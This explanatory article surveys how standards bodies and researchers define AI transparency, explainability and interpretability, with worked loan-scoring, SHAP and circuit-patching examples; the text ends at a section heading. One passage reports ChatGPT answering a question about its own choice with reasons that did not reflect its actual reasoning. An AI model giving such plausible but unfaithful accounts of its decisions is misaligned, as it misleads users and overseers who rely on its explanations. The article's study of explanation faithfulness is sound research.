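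The manual alone would earn level 1 for users. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. The makers could therefore remove the log, the online guide and the announcement and still sell a compliant bear. Winfield and colleagues accept that the minimum may be adequate for some harmless products with limited uses. But they say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and that the correct way to describe a system is to state its level for each group.

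Designers can use the same format before they build anything. For an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, the designers choose level 3 for accident investigators and explain that they go no higher because the robot has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. Winfield and colleagues think this is a useful habit because it makes a company justify the transparency it leaves out.

The standard's statement of purpose, reprinted in Standards Norway's *IEEE 7001*, includes the case of a credit-scoring system whose mistake leads to someone being refused a loan. An assessor of such a system at a bank would first have to decide who its users are. If applicants count as users, they could find out at level 3 why the system refused them. If only loan officers count as users, applicants are members of the public. Under the public levels that Winfield and colleagues describe, an applicant would then learn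 that she was dealing with a machine and what data it collected, but not why it refused her.

### Whether the answer is true

An assessor can check that a robot has a "why?" function by using it, but must do much more to check that its answers give the robot's actual reasons. Winikoff and colleagues examined one of the standard's examples, a medical diagnosis system that clinicians can ask "why?" and "what if?". They found that the assessment did not cover how anyone would know whether an explanation matched the actual reason.

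Their alternative is a scoresheet for recording how reliable a system's explanations are and what makes them reliable. They have most confidence in explanations that come directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what it did. When a separate program produces the explanations, as at the bank, they suggest testing it. One test is to look for two cases with different outcomes where the second case has every feature mentioned in the explanation of the first. For example, if a letter gives two missed payments as the reason for refusing a loan, but the bank has lent money to somebody else with two missed payments, the explanation is incomplete.

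The letter about low income would pass that test, because the bank doesn't lend to anyone who earns less than €18,000. Winikoff and colleagues also suggest changing the stated reason to see whether the system's behaviour changes. The letter would fail this test, because the postcode rule would still exclude the applicant if their income were higher. So the choice of test matters, but the IEEE levels for users, as Winikoff and colleagues summarise them, include neither.

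They also filled in the scoresheet for ChatGPT, after asking it to plan a three-day visit to Wellington. It did quite well on the range of questions it could answer, but they had no information on whether its answers reflected its actual reasons. When they asked why it hadn't recommended a particular café, it listed reasons to go there. A chatbot like this can give an assessor answers to consider at levels 3 and 4, whether or not those answers are reliable.

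Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed a draft of the standard for the European Commission's research centre. They thought the levels were mostly well defined, but warned that assessors might interpret words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" differently. They also thought it wasn't obvious how to assess the highest levels systematically, for instance when a system has to explain itself in natural language, and that the draft seemed to assume that techniques good enough for those levels already existed. The working group had deliberately set some levels beyond current practice, so it wouldn't have disputed all of these points.

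An experiment with robot shop assistants shows that a transparency measure may not reveal what causes a robot's behaviour. For *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* (2024), Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues put up extra explanatory signs for one group of customers, following IEEE 7001. In every group, a hidden operator chose the robot's lines by pressing buttons. This is a common method in robotics research, and the team told participants about the study's objectives afterwards. But a customer would have needed to know about the operator to understand why the robot had recommended a drill.

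### Open to inspection

Winfield and colleagues left open whether something is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but can't understand the behaviour that emerges, as may be the case for a deep neural network.

Under the IEEE definition, giving the applicant the bank's unlabelled parameters doesn't seem to count as transparency, because they mean nothing to the applicant. But the working group disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or someone must put it in context, which could introduce errors and bias. In the same discussion, they write that deep networks are a challenge to explainability at least, "if not necessarily to transparency in general". This suggests that access to the parts counts for something.

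ETSI, a European standards body that works mainly on telecommunications, gives access more weight in its definition. Its Technical Specification TS 104 224, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), defines transparency as the property of an action "to be open to inspection with no hidden properties". A network whose developer has published everything would seem to qualify, unless "hidden properties" includes those that nobody has discovered yet. ETSI says in a note that it doesn't intend to affect the protection of intellectual property, so a company can apparently keep parts of a process secret and still claim to meet the definition. ETSI also points out that in computer science "transparent" can have nearly the opposite meaning, describing a process that works without the user noticing it.

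ETSI prefers the word "explicability" because it says "explainability" is not commonly accepted in British English. It defines explicability as the property of an action "to be able to be accounted for or understood", or more informally, being able to "show your working". ETSI calls the two words interchangeable, but its list of terms also reprints the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of explainability, which is a property of a system that expresses important factors. These definitions differ because an action is explicable if an investigator can account for it from the records, even if the system expressed nothing.

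ETSI uses the term "static explicability" for documentation of a system. The maker has to record the system's purpose, where its data comes from, what each data source is for, and who is liable for correcting errors. ETSI also strongly recommends describing how the maker judged the data's quality. In ETSI's example, a camera identifies animals that cross a suburban garden at night. A layperson who has read the documents could test the system by getting a dog to walk past. Neither the documentation nor the test requires anyone to know how the network tells animals apart.

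Run-time explicability concerns the system in operation. The documentation must identify which events the system logs, and each log record must contain enough information to identify what triggered the event. ETSI recommends including the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. One stated purpose is to prevent an AI component from "denying" that it took part in an action. The committee works on security, where proving who did what is a familiar problem.

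ETSI's stated goal is to make the rationale for a decision clear, but what triggers a decision isn't necessarily the rationale for it. The bank could log the arrival of every application, the version of the network and the resulting refusal without discovering that the network excludes certain postcodes. ETSI describes explainable AI methods that might reveal this, and mentions that researchers have used them to find spurious patterns that models had learned. It presents these methods as a complement to the documents and logs.

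### "How" and "why" at NIST

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the three terms by the question each can answer in its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in January 2023. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user. NIST also describes explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its intended function.

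For the bank, "what happened" might be that an application arrived on Monday, scored 41 and was refused. "How" would be an account of how the network calculated that score from the form. "Why" would be that a score of 41 means the bank expects this applicant to have trouble repaying, perhaps because her income is irregular.

ISO/IEC 22989 instead uses "explainability" for why a system produced a result. If an American supplier promises explainability in NIST's sense, it is promising to explain the system's mechanisms, but a buyer who uses the ISO/IEC definition will expect to learn the important factors behind a result. If the supplier then delivers a diagram of the scoring process, each can believe that the other has misread the contract. IEEE doesn't separate the two questions. It says the general principle behind its transparency standard is that people should always be able to understand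 both why and how a system behaved as it did.

In ordinary English, "How did you decide to refuse me?" and "Why did you refuse me?" can easily get the same answer, but NIST had a reason for separating them. In a 2021 report for NIST on the psychology of explainability and interpretability, David Broniatowski distinguished a description of how a model produced its output from the meaning a person needs to make a decision. An engineer looking for a bug wants the description, while a loan officer usually wants the meaning. The distinction is useful, but NIST's labels will confuse some researchers because mechanistic interpretability, for example, falls under what NIST calls explainability.

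### Explanation accuracy

NIST had dealt with false explanations more directly in another document. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also known as NISTIR 8312, Phillips and colleagues set out these principles:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanations.
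- Explanation accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or accurately reflects the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

The refusal letter about low income satisfies NIST's first principle, because it gives a reason, and the second, because the applicant understands it, but it fails on explanation accuracy. Under the March 2025 draft of TS 6254, the letter is a justification and therefore an acceptable explanation. A buyer who uses NIST's principles can call it inaccurate, which is probably closer to the applicant's own view.

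Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. If the applicant really could not have repaid the loan, the bank made the right decision but gave the wrong reason for it. A system can also make a wrong decision and explain it accurately, for example by reporting that it refused someone because of a typing error in the form.

Accuracy can also conflict with the principle that explanations should be meaningful. A complete record of the network's calculations would be accurate, but the applicant couldn't use it. A short letter has to leave things out, and the bank has to judge which omissions make it misleading. The principles don't include a test for that, or a score at which an explanation becomes accurate enough.

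The knowledge-limits principle concerns when a system should decline to answer. Suppose an applicant has just arrived from abroad, has no local credit history, and resembles no one in the bank's past records. The network will still produce a score unless someone has built in a way for it to decline. Neither transparency nor explainability in the ISO/IEC sense requires a system to be able to do so.

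### IEEE's work on explainable AI

IEEE also has documents specifically about explainable AI. One of them, IEEE 2894-2024, is a published guide to an architectural framework for explainable AI. It covers types of methods, the situations that suit them and ways to evaluate their performance. IEEE guides offer options and suggestions rather than the requirements a standard can contain, so a company can use IEEE 2894 to choose a method but can't cite it as proof that its product passed a test.

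The stated scope of IEEE project P2976 is to define the requirements that a method, algorithm or system must satisfy to be recognised as explainable, with separate categories for partial and full explainability. That would go further than IEEE 7001, under which a system can earn a transparency level for users by having a "why?" function, but nobody has to decide whether the system as a whole is explainable. The P2976 committee would also have to decide whether a fluent but false answer counts as an explanation. The P marks a project rather than an approved standard, so suppliers have nothing to conform to yet.

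## What do machine-learning researchers mean by an interpretable model?

A bank achieves ISO transparency by sending the right information to the right people. In machine-learning research, transparency is more often a property of the model itself. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the word for an understanding of a model's mechanism, and treats it as the opposite of being a black box. This kind of transparency doesn't require the bank to communicate anything. Its simple scoring formula would qualify even if the bank kept it secret, and no number of published reports would make its network transparent. The nearest ISO/IEC term to Lipton's transparency is therefore intrinsic interpretability.

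Lipton wrote "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" because researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He thought it covered several separate ideas, and that anyone who claims interpretability should specify which one they mean. He suggested that people want interpretability when they have aims that the usual test, comparing a model's predictions with the correct answers, doesn't capture. He cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Testing the model on past records would not reveal this problem, though a doctor who could read the model might notice it.

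### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

Lipton considers the transparency of the whole model, its parts and the procedure that trained it. He calls a whole model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. A loan officer could do this by hand for the three-term formula. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human patience is limited, so people's estimates of a reasonable time can differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

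Simulatability depends on size more than on the type of model. Nobody can hold a weighted sum with 5,000 terms in their head, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent. With a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, a person could follow every individual decision without grasping the whole tree. A tree twelve questions deep can have 4,096 endpoints, but any one applicant passes through only twelve questions.

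Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The −15 for a missed payment has one, but an input called "factor 7", which an engineer made by combining forty columns of data, does not. Even a well-labelled parameter can mislead. Lipton notes that a model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include old age or a weak immune system.

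Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, which are weighted sums like the bank's formula, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning lacked this guarantee.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Someone with a calculator could simulate a neural network of three units, but training that network again might produce different parameters. Linear models sometimes match the accuracy of neural networks only after engineers have transformed the inputs until people can no longer interpret them, so the models are no longer decomposable. So there is no general answer to whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks.

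Later writers kept Lipton's terms but changed the scheme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The three-unit network is a counterexample if "algorithmic" refers to training. The claim makes more sense if "algorithmic transparency" refers to the process that leads from input to output, as it does in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). A buyer who asks for algorithmic transparency could therefore get either a proof about training or a description of the trained model, depending on the researcher.

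Lipton treats post-hoc explanation as a separate kind of interpretability. It includes written reasons, pictures of what a network responds to, and similar past cases, and it can be useful without showing how the model works. He points out that it is the only kind people have, since they explain their decisions without knowing what their brains did. Such explanations can be misleading, as in his example of university admissions, where officials have credited "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that may have disguised discrimination.

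### Understandable to whom

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present things so that a human can understand them. The definition doesn't specify whether the human should understand the mechanism, the output or something else. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition and specifies that the human should understand "a model's behavior". Lipton would presumably have specified the mechanism.

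Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems don't need to be interpretable. One example is a machine that sorts letters by postcode, because people have tested such machines thoroughly and their mistakes do little harm. They think explanations become necessary when nobody can fully specify the problem. For example, a bank may want its model to be fair but be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance.

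"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" mainly proposed that researchers test interpretability instead of relying on "you'll know it when you see it". The most direct test gives the explanation to the people who need it, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do their job better. An easier test gives lay people a simplified task. The easiest needs no people and uses a proxy, such as the number of rules in a model, but someone should first show that the proxy tracks what people understand.

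The refusal letter about low income does much better on one of the simplified tasks than on another. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. Anyone who applied the letter's rule would be right 97% of the time, which is the rule's behavioural accuracy. In counterfactual simulation, a person has to say what change would produce a different output. Someone using the letter's rule would say that the applicant needs to earn at least €18,000. Of the 200 applicants below that income, 90 live in the excluded postcodes and the bank would refuse them anyway, so that answer is right for only 55% of the 200.

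### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. An inherently interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to people in its field. For example, it might have very few terms, or a rule that more missed payments can never improve a score. Rudin doesn't offer a single definition, because she thinks the right restrictions depend on the field.

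Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. The first kind corresponds to ISO/IEC's opaque box and the second to its closed box. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts used to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could interpret COMPAS if the company published it. If she is right, COMPAS is a closed box but not an opaque one.

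Rudin called it a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, that interpretable models have to be less accurate, as many researchers believed. On records from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS found a three-rule model that was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The three-rule model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

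Rudin had also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by reading its models, finding faults in the data and starting again.

These results date from 2018 or earlier and mostly concern tables of data. They are still good evidence against using an opaque network to score loans. They don't help much with chatbots, because a short list of rules can't generate an essay. Rudin acknowledged that interpretability was also much harder to define for images.

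Rudin's best-known argument against post-hoc explanations is that they "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This follows if an explanation is what Rudin means by one, a second model built to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour, but not if it is a statement about a single decision. A letter that gave the applicant's postcode as the reason for her refusal would be entirely faithful, but the bank couldn't use it in place of the model to decide other applications.

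Rudin's other argument, that an accurate imitation can rely on different inputs, is harder to answer. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history but doesn't use race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model could imitate the first quite well with a rule about race. Someone using that rule to explain a high prediction would then tell a defendant that it was high because he is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it analysed COMPAS. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

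### Replies to Rudin

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that a claim of inherent interpretability needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that gives each word a weight. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered, until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the network's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore test models that are said to be inherently interpretable in the same way as post-hoc explanations.

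How much this reply weakens Rudin's argument depends on the model. A three-rule list is clearly interpretable, because the rules are the whole computation. Attention weights are one step in a long computation, so a person who reads them has not read the rest. The reply is strongest when researchers make one part of a model readable and then call the whole model interpretable.

Being able to read a model may not help people notice its mistakes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which some participants saw a clear model with few inputs. They became better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. A simulatable model may still be the right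 choice for a court, but the court can't assume that people will catch its errors.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg's more lasting contribution is to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. The letter about low income is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst combination when a judge relies on an explanation of a defendant's risk score, since the judge has no reason to doubt the explanation.

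Most of the standards' definitions don't include a test of faithfulness. NIST's principle of explanation accuracy comes closest to including one, and IEEE's honesty condition would exclude many unfaithful explanations. Behavioural accuracy, in the draft of TS 6254, is closer to what researchers call fidelity and doesn't test faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that measuring whether an explanation improves people's work doesn't show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the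 highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. This system would do well on Doshi-Velez and Kim's most direct test, which uses real doctors and real diagnoses.

Researchers instead look for contradictions between an explanation and the model. They may erase the inputs that the explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes, or keep only those inputs and check whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use depended on assumptions that researchers rarely stated. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Another is that each input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg endorse neither assumption, and both create problems for the most popular explanation method.

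An explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to judge faithfulness by degree, so that they could call a method faithful enough for film reviews, for example, but not for answering questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect measures they use can lead to different conclusions.

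### One explanation for two different models

The most popular explanation method is probably SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. It is a form of feature attribution, meaning that it gives each input a share of the credit for an output. SHAP takes its shares from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. The formula for the share of input i is:

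φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i. The term v(S) is the output when the model has only the inputs in S, and |S| is how many there are. In effect, the inputs arrive one at a time, in every possible order, and each input's share is the average change in the output when it arrives. With two inputs there are only two orders, so the formula becomes:

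φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(2)]

Suppose the bank is choosing between two models that give applicants risk points for missed payments and for having a temporary job contract. It refuses anyone with 30 points or more.

| The applicant has | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments only | 10 | 25 |
| Temporary contract only | 20 | 35 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

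An applicant with both gets 60 points from either model, and the Shapley values divide them like this:

Model A, missed payments: ½ (10 − 0) + ½ (60 − 20) = 25

Model A, temporary contract: ½ (20 − 0) + ½ (60 − 10) = 35

Model B, missed payments: ½ (25 − 0) + ½ (60 − 35) = 25

Model B, temporary contract: ½ (35 − 0) + ½ (60 − 25) = 35

The applicant would get the same explanation from both models, 25 points for the payments and 35 for the contract. But Model B adds just those two numbers, while Model A adds 10 for the payments, 20 for the contract and another 30, called an interaction, because the two problems occur together. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. Each input here therefore gets 15 more points, and the totals of 25 and 35 happen to match Model B's numbers.

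Under Model A, the applicant could get the loan by fixing either problem, because she would have 20 points without the missed payments and 10 with a permanent contract. Under Model B, only a permanent contract would help, because clearing the missed payments would still leave her with 35 points and another refusal. She can't tell from the explanation which model applies to her.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) has a similar example with the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where all three inputs equal 1 and average zero across the population. Each input gets an equal share of the output, even though changing x₂ or x₃ would have twice the effect of changing x₁.

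### Is SHAP wrong?

The attributions 25 and 35 correctly answer a question about how to divide credit. Lundberg and Lee prove that, given a definition of a missing input, only the Shapley value has three properties they want: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) also reports a study in which 34 people were shown a model where a fever and a cough together raised a patient's risk by 60 points. When asked to divide the points between the symptoms, more people chose an equal split than any other division, and SHAP also splits them equally.

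That is evidence of plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg list Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness. The two loan models show why the difference matters. The attributions are misleading only if someone takes them as a description of how the model works or as advice on what to change, but a rejected applicant is likely to want one or the other.

"Missing" also needs a definition. In the loan example, it means that the applicant has no missed payments or has a permanent contract. Lundberg and Lee instead average the model's output over the possible values of the missing inputs, which can produce different shares. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them with the results. They cite a study of six methods in which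 the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that the methods rank the inputs in the same order.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee propose reporting interactions separately, which partly solves the problem. Model A's explanation then becomes 10 for the payments, 20 for the contract and 30 for the interaction, while Model B's becomes 25, 35 and 0, so the applicant can tell the models apart. But a form with 20 entries has 190 pairs, and an interaction among three entries would still be divided up and hidden. At some point, it might be easier to give her a simpler model than to explain all the interactions.

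Even a complete list of interactions wouldn't show how a model calculates its outputs. SHAP uses only those outputs, so two programs that calculate identical scores in different ways get identical attributions, provided SHAP treats missing inputs the same way for both. To tell the programs apart, researchers have to look inside them, as they do when they search a network for circuits.

Models that agree on decisions can also get different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models with the same yes-or-no predictions. In about 35% of them, the correlation between the models' SHAP rankings was below 0.5. In one case, two models both rated a defendant as high risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for one and age for the other. One model was a collection of decision trees and the other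 was based on a weighted sum, and such models can calculate different scores while agreeing on every decision in a dataset. It is therefore more natural to conclude that the two models reasoned differently than to assume that the same predictions require the same reasoning and call SHAP unfaithful.

### How far researchers agree on the words

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who worked on explaining language-processing systems, five of them at universities. Seven treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. Ten associated interpretability with a model's internals, and ten associated explainability with its outputs. These groups overlap, so at least two people treated the words as interchangeable but still associated interpretability with the internals.

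Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024. Those in industry used terms more consistently than the academics did. The interviewees mentioned SHAP more than any other method, and 11 thought the methods they used were insufficient for their goals. Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from so few people, all in one field.

Published definitions vary at least as much. Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Rudin treats them as near opposites, since one explains a model only after failing to make it interpretable. Nannini and colleagues define interpretability as a person's ability to understand how a system functions, and explainability as the ability to communicate it. Sarpong and Commey treat interpretability as a property of the model, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its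 behaviour from its structure alone.

A review by Paterakis and colleagues associates interpretability with how a model made a decision and explainability with why. NIST's framework uses the two terms the other way round.

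## What does mechanistic interpretability count as understanding a model?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the steps between a model's input and its output, which SHAP can't show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. At the bank, such a finding would be about the network itself, and the applicant might never hear of it.

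### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain at least part of how an input becomes an output. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. Suppose a researcher at the bank can work out an applicant's postcode from the values in the network's second layer. Her finding is mechanistic in the broad sense, but to meet the narrow definition she must also show that the postcode information affects the score, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

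The other two senses are cultural. "Mechanistic interpretability" can mean the work of a particular community, which grew out of concern about AI safety, or it can mean all research on interpreting AI. In the first sense, the label depends on who did the research, so two identical experiments could get different labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the field's history. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish his work from saliency methods, which are related to SHAP and mark the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output. He and his colleagues then moved on to language models, where other researchers had already spent years studying the insides of networks.

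Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, one that requires an explanation to give a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this definition would exclude most of the field's early work and hasn't been widely adopted.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed a definition with four conditions, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out:

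- Model-level: the explanation is about the network, not the product around it.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist inside the network.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows a continuous chain of causes, step by step.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that someone can test.

The bank's letter about low income fails to meet at least two of these conditions. It mentions nothing inside the network, and it leaves out every step between the application form and the refusal. It does make a testable prediction, that the applicant would get the loan with a higher income, but that prediction is false.

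An honest letter saying "We refused you because of your postcode" would also fail, because it wouldn't identify the units that respond to postcodes or show how they lower the score. An explanation could meet all four conditions and still be no use to the applicant, because none of them concerns an audience. For example, eighty pages of diagrams that only a dozen specialists can follow might qualify. Explainability in the ISO TS 6254 sense, by contrast, depends on whether a given audience can comprehend the reasons.

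### Features, and neurons that seem to have several jobs

Researchers usually call a network's units neurons, and they call the value that a neuron outputs for a particular input its activation. A layer of 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 activations for each token, which is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes. Researchers treat this list of numbers as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. They then look for directions in the space that correspond to something recognisable, such as French text or unpaid debts, and call such a direction a feature. To measure how strongly a feature is present, they multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products:

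strength of a feature = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Features do not always lie along single neurons, so researchers cannot simply study the neurons one at a time. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts across the same neurons.

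Two neurons are enough to store three features in this way. Suppose the features have these directions:

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the strengths of the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The next layer can turn the negative numbers into zeros, leaving only feature 1. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the strengths are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features can still be detected, but at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and none of them can be detected. The arrangement therefore works only when few features are present at once. It also prevents anyone from identifying the features by studying a single neuron, because features 2 and 3 both set the first neuron to −0.5.

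A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the features again. In its simplest form, it does the following:

fⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · a + bⱼ)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here a is the list of activations, fⱼ is the strength of feature j, and â is the autoencoder's reconstruction of a from the features. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training minimises the loss. The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers do not specify the concepts in advance. A person or another model reads the texts in which each feature is strongest and gives it a label.

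Barez and colleagues date the use of this method on models with billions of parameters to about mid-2024. The labels can still be wrong. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a feature may appear to represent a concept but be inactive for some examples of it. For instance, a feature labelled "late payments" might be inactive for late credit-card payments because a more specific feature covers those.

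### Changing an activation

A label describes when a feature is active. To find out whether the feature affects the output, a researcher has to change it. One common method is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a "clean" prompt and on a "corrupted" prompt that differs in some chosen respect. She then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation copied from the clean run, and measures how far the output moves:

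Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with component k patched) − F(corrupted run)

F is a measure of the output, such as the score of the right next word minus the score of a wrong one. Researchers usually take a large Δ as evidence that component k contributes to the behaviour. If they find several connected components that together carry out a particular computation, they call them a circuit.

### A circuit from start to finish

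Saphra and Wiegreffe's example of a mechanistic explanation is the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue "ABABA" with "B". The circuit is often useful in ordinary text. For example, after "Ms Reyes applied in May. In June, Ms", the next word is very likely to be "Reyes".

The circuit consists of attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Assuming that each word is a single token, it works like this:

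1. At every position, a head in an early layer adds information about the previous word. At "Reyes", it adds that the previous word was "Ms".
2. At the final "Ms", a head in a later layer gives most weight to earlier positions where the previous word was also "Ms". The only such position is "Reyes".
3. The later head copies the word at that position, which raises the score of "Reyes" as the next word.

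Suppose a researcher wants to check this in a small model, with the score of "Reyes" minus the score of "Patel" as F. On the clean prompt, F is 5. She corrupts the prompt by changing the first "Ms" to "Dr". The later head no longer has a match, and F falls to 1. When she restores the early head's activation at "Reyes", F rises to 4:

Δ(early head) = 4 − 1 = 3

The early head seems to be part of the circuit. But she could have corrupted the prompt by changing "Reyes" to "Patel" instead. The model then predicts "Patel", and F is −5. Restoring the later head's output at the final "Ms" brings F up to 3, while restoring the early head's output does nothing:

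Δ(later head) = 3 − (−5) = 8

Δ(early head) = −5 − (−5) = 0

The early head is just as necessary as before, but it scores zero because the information it adds (that the previous word was "Ms") is the same in both prompts. A researcher who ran only the second test would leave it out of the circuit.

These numbers are invented, but Lan and colleagues list the choice of corrupted prompt among the known pitfalls of patching. Another is the choice of F, since switching from raw scores to probabilities can change which components appear most important. They add that a large Δ for every component doesn't show that a circuit is well defined, and that researchers must also check whether each component is necessary.

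Even a correct account of these heads is incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that an end-to-end explanation would also have to cover how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern and how attention to the earlier occurrences leads to a prediction. The circuit also explains only one behavior and has no bearing on whether the model would recommend giving Ms Reyes a loan.

Careful researchers can also find different mechanisms for the same behaviour. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct but couldn't be compared directly because their experimental methods differed. Lan and colleagues also cite work suggesting that several distinct circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. The two loan models with identical SHAP values raised a similar problem,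 and looking inside the network doesn't automatically solve it. This is one reason Lan and colleagues want a system for auditing such findings.

### How much of a model the methods recover

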